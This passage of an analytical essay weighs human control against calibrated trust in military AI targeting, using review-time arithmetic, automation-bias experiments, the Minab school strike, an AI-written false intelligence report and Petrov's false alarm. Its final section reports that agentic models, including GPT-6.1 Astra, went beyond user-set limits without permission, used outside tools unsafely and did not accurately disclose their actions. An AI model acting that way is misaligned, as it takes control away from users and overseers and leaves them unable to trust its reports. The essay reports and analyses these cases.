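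In their other scenario, commanders create the shortage of time themselves. It comes from 2023 and 2024 articles in the magazines +972 and Local Call about Israeli targeting in Gaza, which relied on anonymous sources. One source said automation had raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to make sure it was a man. If these accounts are accurate, the enemy wasn't forcing anyone to decide in 20 seconds. Amoroso and colleagues consider the reported practice unlawful, but their point about induced haste would hold even if it were lawful.

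They add that career concerns can push people the same way. An officer who overrides the program and turns out to be wrong will bear the blame herself, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Giving an officer more time won't help much if she has a good reason not to use it. Their remedies include interfaces that slow people down at the most serious decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that makes users sceptical of a system as well as familiar with it.

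### How long each recommendation gets

Volume becomes a problem when the review work takes more time than the reviewers have. If a headquarters kept ten reviewers on duty around the clock, it would have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of reviewer time a day.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each, with ten reviewers on duty | Reviewers on duty needed to give each 14.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 1 |
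| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.44 minutes | 100 |

A reviewer with 14.4 minutes may be able to watch the video again, check the no-strike list and call an analyst, but in 1.44 minutes (about 86 seconds) she can do little more than look at the picture and the score.

Even these figures are optimistic. They leave no time for breaks or handovers, and keeping ten posts filled day and night takes at least thirty people on eight-hour shifts. They also hold only if recommendations arrive evenly. If half of the 1,000 arrive during a four-hour battle, the reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each. Some decisions must be made faster than the average allows, such as when a truck will reach a village in four minutes.

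These target volumes are realistic. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*, Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, and people still validate the targets. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have 8.4 minutes per target. Many of these detections probably never become strike proposals, so the real burden may be lighter, although exhausted staff will work more slowly.

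If ten reviewers shared the 100 targets a day reported from Gaza, they would have more than two hours for each, so volume alone wouldn't explain a 20-second check. However, the 100-a-day and 20-second figures come from different articles and may not describe the same targets.

A force with 86 seconds to review each recommendation can add reviewers, set the program to report only its more certain detections, or strike less often. Each option has drawbacks, and Balis and O'Neill could fairly reply that no army can hire ten times as many reviewers whenever its software produces ten times as many targets. But that is a judgement about how much the army values human control. In missile defence, extra reviewers would not help, because the shortage is of time before impact.

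### Opacity and explanations

Engineers have tried to make neural networks less opaque by building AI that explains its outputs. Balis and O'Neill are not much reassured, because an explanation is "a story about a decision" and may be false even when it is compelling. Suppose a program marks a truck as a radar and gives the truck's roof antenna as the reason, when it actually relied on the tree cover. An officer who reads that explanation may be worse off than one who gets none, because she has less reason to look for herself.

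This makes it hard to control a system by reviewing its reasoning, and just as hard to know when to trust it. An officer who can't tell whether the program responded to the antenna or the trees doesn't know whether to believe it where there are no trees. Balis and O'Neill think rigorous testing may be enough to justify using a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, but they call trust without adequate testing "blind trust". They also admit that nobody has a satisfactory way to test systems that learn.

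Armed forces have fewer real results to test AI against than most other users do. A bank's trading software makes thousands of decisions a day, and the bank can quickly see whether they made money. Wars are infrequent, the result of a command decision may take months to appear, and by then many other things have affected it. Exercises and simulations help, though Balis and O'Neill accept that they only approximate real operations.

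Success at one task may also be poor evidence of success at another. A gun's good record against missiles over open sea, for example, does little to show that an image classifier can recognise trucks in a village. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, but warns against extending autonomous targeting from tightly constrained air defence to ground operations and cities. The newer systems are trained rather than programmed, and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions that differ from their training.

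Some kinds of control still work fairly well when a program is opaque. A commander who can't follow a program's reasoning can still limit where and when it operates, and can switch it off. These limits may do more good than a dubious explanation. But she can't use them to judge whether a particular recommendation is right, as she must when a program nominates targets one by one.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. It argues that opacity, automation bias and the use of statistics in place of legal judgement all weaken people's ability to apply the law of war. The protection of civilians could then decline gradually as states come to accept less human judgement. If this is right, growing trust in a system could be a warning sign.

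### Rivals and misuse

Balis and O'Neill argue that once one side uses AI to speed up its decisions, the other feels pressure to follow. This is plausible, and it explains why a force might adopt AI sooner than it would like. But this pressure isn't evidence that the AI is safe or even useful. Two armies can push each other into using equally bad software, and an army gains nothing by striking the wrong targets, such as well-drilling rigs, faster than its enemy does.

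Ukraine, which has more reason than most states to adopt military AI quickly, warned in a submission to the United Nations that competition to put AI into weapons could start a new and more dangerous arms race, and that relying on AI too heavily could cause people to lose control of critical military processes. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* (2025) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone is governing it, which shortens decision times and raises the risk of escalation. Its proposals include agreements between the United States and China to notify each other of incidents.

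Rivalry between states is still a problem for people who want to preserve control by slowing down. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty to restrain warfare at AI speed, but they concede that relations between the major powers make one unlikely, and suggest national doctrine and military manuals as a second-best option. A state that restrains itself alone may be at a disadvantage, but how much of one depends on the task. A few seconds can decide whether a ship survives a missile, but a strike that a staff has planned for two days is unlikely to fail because the lawyer took another hour.

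The claim about misuse is the least developed of the six. Balis and O'Neill state it in their summary but argue for it only indirectly. Watching a program closely won't stop a commander from using it for an unlawful attack, but trust won't stop him either, and he may do more harm with a system that his staff trust.

Accidental misuse is different because oversight can sometimes catch it. Someone might notice, for instance, that a unit is using a program in towns when its developers tested it only in open country. But oversight doesn't always work. Balis and O'Neill report that people regained a role in the Patriot air-defence system's decisions after it shot down a friendly aircraft, and that it later shot down another. They seem to think that failures come from organisations as well as machines, so supervising the machine more closely addresses only part of the problem. That is a good reason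 to oversee the organisation too, for example by auditing who used a program and for what.

### From weak control to trust

By 2026 many critics of military AI had accepted similar premises but drawn the opposite conclusion. In September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, warned against mistaking an approval button for human control and described AI shortening work from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and the ethics researcher Joe Chapa also raised concerns about the speed and opacity of these systems.

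Balis and O'Neill could have agreed with most of that. But the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control among the dangers to discuss, which implies that control is worth saving. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, also argues that faster systems make errors harder to catch, which suggests limiting their use. A contributor to Small Wars Journal (2026) expects the pressure for autonomy to grow as the weapons become more effective, and considers the main policy question to be where in targeting humans must keep control.

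The same facts can support such different conclusions because all six premises concern the weakness of control or the pressure to adopt AI, and none is about whether trust would work better. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland treats control and trust as two ways of shaping the relationship between people and machines, which may or may not be compatible. Even if control fails, trust may not succeed. If people can't control an AI system properly, a force could respond by trusting it, but could also use the system less, give it a narrower task or allow more time for decisions.

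Part of the difficulty is that Balis and O'Neill begin with acceptance. They describe the promise of human control as a response to the "acceptance challenge" posed by military AI, and they worry that without trust, forces will adopt AI more slowly than some of their adversaries. Trust might well solve that problem, but it doesn't make a program any better at recognising a radar truck. If officers widely trusted a poor program, the problem of mistaken strikes would get worse even as acceptance improved.

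Balis and O'Neill can recommend trust as more than a way of getting people to use AI only if a force can find out how far a system deserves trust, even though people can't follow its workings or keep up with its output. *Trust by Design?* partly meets this condition by calling for "assured reliance", which is trust supported by clear claims, evidence and accountability. Balis and O'Neill also want continuing checks that a system remains trustworthy, much as air forces check that an aircraft remains fit to fly. But people must have the authority to withdraw a system from use when it fails these checks, so this kind of trust depends on some human control.

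The example of the ten reviewers shows how trust and control might work together. With 10,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers could spend 30 seconds on each of the 9,000 that the force regards as routine, which would leave 9.9 minutes for each of the other 1,000. They would trust the program more in the easy cases so that they could control it better in the hard ones. This works only if the 9,000 really are easy, and the six premises don't show that anyone can test the program well enough to know that.

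## How well people check what AI recommends

Ten reviewers are a safeguard only if they notice a program's mistakes, however much time they have for each recommendation. They may miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An officer shows this bias when she approves a strike on a well-drilling rig because the program labeled it a radar, or overlooks a real radar because the program didn't mark it. Reviewers can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because a machine gave it. Psychologists have found that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it still does better than they do.

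Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice can both kill people. A ship's crew who ignore a correct missile warning may do more harm than a crew who believe a false one. Experiments on how people check AI advice therefore need to measure how often they accept good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice.

### A chatbot that was wrong about half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both. They ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in all. Each participant answered seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

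For each puzzle, participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but did not have to follow its answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they submitted that answer 79.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for the people working alone.

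The 79.8% figure overstates the harm. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed its bad advice would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure.

Using the chatbot was still reasonable. People who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, counting both its right and wrong answers, which is more than people solved alone. If they had kept behaving the same way, the chatbot would have had to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before it left them worse off. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be sensible. But these figures count every puzzle equally, and a commander can't count targets that way, because correctly identifying a radar doesn't make up for her force hitting a clinic by mistake.

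### Thirty seconds to decide

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for all puzzles but one. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and let the rest take as long as they liked.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle that came without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

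Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles, but it didn't make them follow wrong advice more often. They seem to have followed right advice less often, although Shaw and Nave found no statistically reliable difference between the two effects. Some people may have run out of time.

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in the debate about the Iran war, cites a more alarming number from the same study. It says the 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The number is genuine, but it comes from a different comparison. Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and, for cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, compared people who gave its answer with people who rejected its answer and solved the puzzle. The time limit made the odds of following the chatbot,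 relative to solving the puzzle, 3.19 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), so the data fit anything from almost no change to a roughly tenfold increase.

Most of that change came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Under time pressure, their share rose by about 8 percentage points, while the share who rejected the answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%.

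The officer with 20 seconds only has to approve or reject a target, so she can stop a bad strike without working out what the vehicle really is. Haste may therefore harm her decision less than the tripled odds suggest. But the participants had all the information they needed to solve the puzzle, whereas she has only an image, a map and a score.

### Money, feedback and trust

The third experiment tested whether people check more carefully if they have a reason to. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among people without the money and feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

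Even these people gave the chatbot's wrong answer more than half the time. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it. Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so it is unclear which had the larger effect. An army would find the feedback harder to provide, since it often learns the results of its decisions late or not at all.

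People's confidence was somewhat related to accuracy, but it was a poor guide because it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. People may also find it harder to admit they don't know once a machine has given them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial reason to be accurate. An intelligence analyst who can't identify a vehicle ought to say so, but a high-confidence label from a program could discourage her.

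Shaw and Nave also asked people how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often, while those who did well on a short intelligence test followed them less often. The trust questionnaire came after the puzzles, so people's experience with the chatbot may have affected their replies. Still, the result suggests that trying to improve military decisions by making officers trust AI more in general would lead them to miss more of its mistakes.

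### Aircraft, civilians and a random robot

Earlier experiments used tasks closer to war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be and asked participants how much they knew about AI.

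Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to a new system could make them rely on it too much, and only longer training would correct this. But the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't follow anyone through a course, so this conclusion about training is a guess.

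In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) put volunteers in the position of a drone operator, after showing them pictures of civilian victims so that they would take the task seriously. The volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol that marked it as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, said which it was, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

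When the robot disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision. Their initial judgements were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%, no better than chance. The robot's advice contained no information, but the volunteers couldn't have known that, and they had seen each image only briefly. The experiment is strong evidence that people who feel unsure easily give up a sound judgement, but weaker evidence about how officers would treat a system whose record they know.

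Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went better. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI alone was better.

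That finding is a problem for defenders of human review. If a program becomes better than analysts at recognising radar trucks, a reviewer who overrules it may add more mistakes than they correct. But an average like this counts every mistake equally. A force might reasonably accept a few more missed radars if its reviewers prevent a strike on a village, and it might want a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy.

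### What volunteers can't show about officers

None of these experiments shows how often a trained officer would approve a wrong target. The volunteers solve unfamiliar problems, whereas an imagery analyst may have looked at thousands of trucks and know what a radar mount looks like from above. Her expertise should help her catch mistakes, but months of working with a program that was nearly always right could make her less watchful.

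The error rate is another big difference. The Wharton chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, so attentive participants had many chances to notice its mistakes. A reviewer whose program is wrong 4% of the time gets one bad recommendation in 25 on average, and may approve many good ones in a row before a bad one appears.

The stakes in a laboratory are also much lower than in targeting, where a mistake can kill people. Since 20 cents and some feedback were enough to double how often participants rejected bad answers, real lives might make officers far more careful. Officers might instead be less careful if a superior counts how many targets they approve. Participants mostly worked alone, while officers in a headquarters have colleagues who can offer a second opinion and superiors who are awkward to contradict. The studies suggest that people often accept wrong advice and that their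 circumstances affect how often, but their percentages, including the 79.8%, cannot be assumed to apply to a targeting cell.

### Forty mistakes in a thousand recommendations

Even without a reliable rate, it is possible to work out how much depends on it. The number of mistakes that get past the reviewers is

*recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss.*

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 4% of them, or 40, are wrong. Reviewers who catch a quarter of the mistakes will miss 30, while reviewers who catch three quarters will miss 10.

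| Share of mistakes that reviewers catch | Mistakes that pass if 2% are wrong | If 4% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| A quarter | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| Three quarters | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Better reviewers therefore prevent 20 wrong strikes in the 4% case, assuming the force carries out every recommendation they approve. Halving the program's error rate without improving the reviewers prevents 15. The 10% case is also plausible. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites +972's report that Israel's Lavender program was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that error rate, reviewers who catch three quarters of the mistakes still let 25 through, nearly as many as poor reviewers let through in the 4% case.

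Reviewers also reject good recommendations. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 960 are sound. If the reviewers who catch three quarters of the mistakes also reject 5% of the sound recommendations, they reject 30 bad targets and 48 good ones. Most of their rejections are wrong, but they still cut the share of mistakes among approved targets from 4% to about 1.1%. A commander who looked only at the rejected targets would not see this improvement and might conclude that her reviewers were unhelpful.

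How much extra reviewers help depends on how many mistakes each one catches and whether they work independently. If each reviewer independently catches a quarter of the mistakes that reach her, it takes five in a row to bring 40 mistakes below 10. But if all five look up the target in the same out-of-date record, none of them will catch a mistake caused by that record.

### The school in Minab

Something like this appears to have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

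The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. UN investigators have attributed it to the United States and concluded that the US didn't do everything feasible to verify the target. Most of what the public knows about how the mistake happened comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Outsiders can't check their account against the investigation's report, which the Pentagon plans to withhold until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

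The officials described a combination of failures. The military's records still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site.

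Old pictures may have contributed to the problem, but they can't fully explain it. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and playground markings had appeared. Somebody still had to look at the pictures and ask whether the site was military.

AI's contribution is much less clear. According to Gupta, a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven nominated the school, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that the site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out among those recommended for the first day. An AI model may have moved the school up the list, but staff may equally have used Maven to organise a list that would have included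 it anyway.

The Decoder also repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If that is right, AI helped produce the target list, but that doesn't show AI added this site. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

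The officials' one specific claim about reliance on AI was that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the claim is accurate, their main mistake was to believe that the software checked for these problems, rather than to believe a doubtful recommendation. The lack of a warning would then have reassured them, though it was no evidence that the intelligence was sound. This fits the form of automation bias in which people overlook a danger because the machine doesn't warn them about it.

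Time was short only because of how the United States had planned the campaign. The administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the list preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. There is a military case for striking many targets at once, but it doesn't justify leaving all the checks to the last moment. The school was a fixed site that had been behind its own walls for about nine years, so staff could have checked it earlier.

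One more officer at the end of the process, looking at the same record, would probably have approved the strike. A check against separate evidence, such as a recent photograph, the analyst's note from 2019 or a public map, would have had a much better chance of catching the mistake. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but according to The Decoder it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out. It is also unclear whether a civilian-harm team would have caught the mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

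Better-calibrated trust could also have helped. Staff who knew that Maven didn't check the age of its data would have had a reason to check it themselves. But they would also have needed control, in the form of time to check and the authority to take a target off the list. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, and it has already caught some anomalies. This is an improvement, but it also gives staff better grounds for the assumption that some of them wrongly made in February, and they may rely on the function too much unless they learn how often it misses something.

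### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report prepared with AI. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, so this detailed account remains an allegation.

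Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of an intelligence report that one source said was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

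CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The claim about a war is one source's opinion. A boarding might have led only to a protest from Beijing, although there was a real risk of a clash between two nuclear powers.

Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who had the manifest information and could perhaps have checked the chatbot's conclusion against it. But Keating also points out that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the AI. It might have taken a specialist to see that the listed materials were harmless. In that case, the analyst's failing was to pass on a conclusion that he or she couldn't check.

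The officers who received the report apparently didn't know that a machine had written it. The standard format made it look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. Automation bias is a poor description of what went wrong for them, because they could hardly have adjusted their trust in a chatbot without knowing that one was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

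The accounts don't give the time between the report and the planned boarding. Ships move slowly, and the military had time to assemble a boarding party and launch aircraft, so somebody could probably have asked to see the manifest sooner. Labeling each statement that came from a chatbot and linking it to the original document would have supported both control and calibrated trust, because officers would have known what to check.

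People eventually stopped the operation, so human control did work. How encouraging that is depends on why they re-examined the intelligence. If the military always does this before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, although very late. If it happened only because one official felt uneasy, the next false report may get through. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials familiar with the systems, the US government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information, which makes it somewhat more plausible that people caught the error by luck.

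### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of a person rightly doubting a machine is Stanislav Petrov's. In September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by several more. He judged that the warning was false and didn't report an attack to his superiors. Keating suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions.

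Petrov had only minutes, because Soviet leaders would have wanted most of a missile's flight time for themselves. But he knew a good deal that the computer didn't display. In later interviews he said the system was new and he didn't fully trust it. It showed only five missiles, while he expected a real American first strike to be enormous, and ground-based radars had detected nothing. He admitted that he had still been far from certain.

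A calculation shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose a surprise attack has a one in 10,000 chance of starting in any given week, and the warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm in one week out of 1,000. Over 10,000 weeks, it would produce about ten false alarms and one true one, so only about one alarm in eleven would mean a real attack. If relations worsened until the weekly chance of an attack was one in 100, there would be about 100 true alarms for every ten false ones, and an officer would be right to believe most of them. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends on how likely an attack is, as well as on the equipment.

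These numbers are invented, and Petrov couldn't have known the real ones. Relations were very tense that month, which made an attack more plausible than usual. The small number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation made it less plausible. He seems to have weighed all of this sensibly, but a single correct decision can't prove that his trust was well calibrated. He is famous because the alarm was false. An officer who dismissed every alarm on principle would have made the same decision that night and would have been disastrously wrong in a real attack.

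Petrov had the control he needed because he was free to decide what to tell his superiors. A second officer might have helped him think, or might have insisted on reporting the alarm to their superiors. A rule requiring him to forward whatever the computer reported would have removed this safeguard while formally keeping a human in the loop. Petrov's freedom to decide was useful because he knew the system's weaknesses, and in this sense calibrated trust and human control depended on each other.

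He also had evidence that had not passed through the computer. If the early-warning system had merged the satellite and radar data into one confidence score, Petrov would have had much less evidence to weigh. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times, so its users' ability to compare sources as Petrov did depends partly on whether its designers keep those sources separate and visible.

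## Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Petrov distrusted the warning system and didn't act on its alarm, so his behaviour matched his attitude. The two can easily differ. A duty officer may distrust the program that marked the truck and still approve the strike, because the truck is about to reach a village and she has nothing else to go on. Another officer may trust the program but hold fire because his orders require a second source. People who write about military AI often call both the attitude and the behaviour "trust", which makes it hard to tell what they are recommending. Four terms help to keep things apart:

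- **Trust** is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable.
- **Trustworthiness** is how far the system deserves that attitude for a given task and setting.
- **Reliance** is behaviour. An officer relies on a program when she acts on its output, whatever she thinks of it.
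- **Confidence** has several meanings. Balis and O'Neill report that some scholars use it for a judgement about one particular event and "trust" for something broader. Engineers also use it for the score, such as 0.87, that a program attaches to a label.

Reliance can go wrong in two ways, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a malfunctioning navigation system by relying on it, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them, which is an example of disuse.

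### Can anyone trust a machine?

McFarland finds that diplomats discussing how to regulate military AI almost never mention relying on trust, and focus instead on people's capacity to ensure that systems behave in specific ways.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that nobody can trust software. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and software is not a person's peer. She adds that nobody should need to trust it, because engineers can find out how likely a system is to do its task, developers can record what they built and how they tested it, and courts can hold developers to account for the damage. After every death caused by a driverless car, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car's sensors had picked up and why it had acted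 as it did.

Bryson's first claim is partly about how to use the word "trust", which most people use more loosely than she does. Her second claim matters more to an officer. Records can help explain a bad strike afterwards, but an officer deciding at 03:10 whether to approve a strike can't rely on them. Bryson would presumably answer that the officer should already know from testing how often the program is right. That may be true of a naval gun that fires at missiles over open sea. But if the program is looking for radar trucks in a valley where nobody has tested it, the officer has to act on an expectation that might be wrong, and most people would call that trust. *Posts in 2018* (Bryson, 2018), summarizing related work with Paul Rauwolf, makes the compatible point that people need less trust the more they know.

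Accountability is also harder to enforce in war. Outsiders learned quickly why driverless cars had crashed, but the Pentagon has withheld its report on the Minab school. Bryson's worry about responsibility is still valid, because a commander who says he trusted the machine may be trying to shift blame onto it.

Heather Roff and David Danks believe that soldiers could trust an autonomous weapon, but that present training and doctrine make this very difficult. Their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, and it is all a soldier needs from a rifle. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, which means knowing why someone acts and so being able to anticipate what they will do in conditions that training never covered.

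The weapons that Roff and Danks have in mind can adapt to changing conditions and make plans that go beyond the immediate goal. Such a weapon is too unpredictable for thin trust, and soldiers can't easily give it thick trust either, because it has no human beliefs or desires for them to understand. They conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy leads to less trust. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, go further and say that soldiers currently have no route to the kind of trust they would need. The slides suggest three changes, and perhaps all are necessary:

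- Give each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs.
- Train the weapon with its whole unit, at boot camp or on missions where little is at stake.
- Change how forces develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

A force could also respond by narrowing the weapon's task. A loitering munition that attacks only one kind of radar signal, in one valley, before dawn, may be predictable enough for thin trust. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* similarly argues that unreliability affects how, when and where forces may use a weapon, but that it doesn't support a blanket conclusion about all autonomous weapons.

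Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the idea of handlers and applies it to opaque AI in general. A dog handler can't read the dog's mind, but has watched it work in many conditions and is responsible for what it does. Wood offers the comparison as a starting point and accepts that machines differ from animals. A software update can change a program overnight, whereas a handler's experience of a dog stays useful for years, and this difference seems especially awkward for armies.

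Balis and O'Neill avoid the dispute about machine minds by adapting the definition so that people trust an AI when they have positive expectations of its performance, without having to assume it has a motive. Often they are also trusting the company that supplies the system. This definition suits an army well because an army can check those expectations against the system's actual performance.

Balis and O'Neill's account of trust seems able to cover ethics, but only if someone specifies the system's task properly. Wood borrows a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. Balis and O'Neill could say that this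 system performs badly if its task includes holding fire when civilians are close. The task also depends on the user. In Wood's example, an army fighting another army may find a highly lethal drone trustworthy, while peacekeepers reasonably don't.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Specifying the task is much harder for general-purpose agents, which are AI systems that plan and use software tools on their own to do whatever a user asks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence helped a model trained to work for long periods to solve difficult problems, but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When its staff tried the model, OpenAI saw failures that its tests had missed and paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's training, starting to monitor whole sequences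 of actions and giving users more control.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was less likely to give up on hard tasks but sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done.

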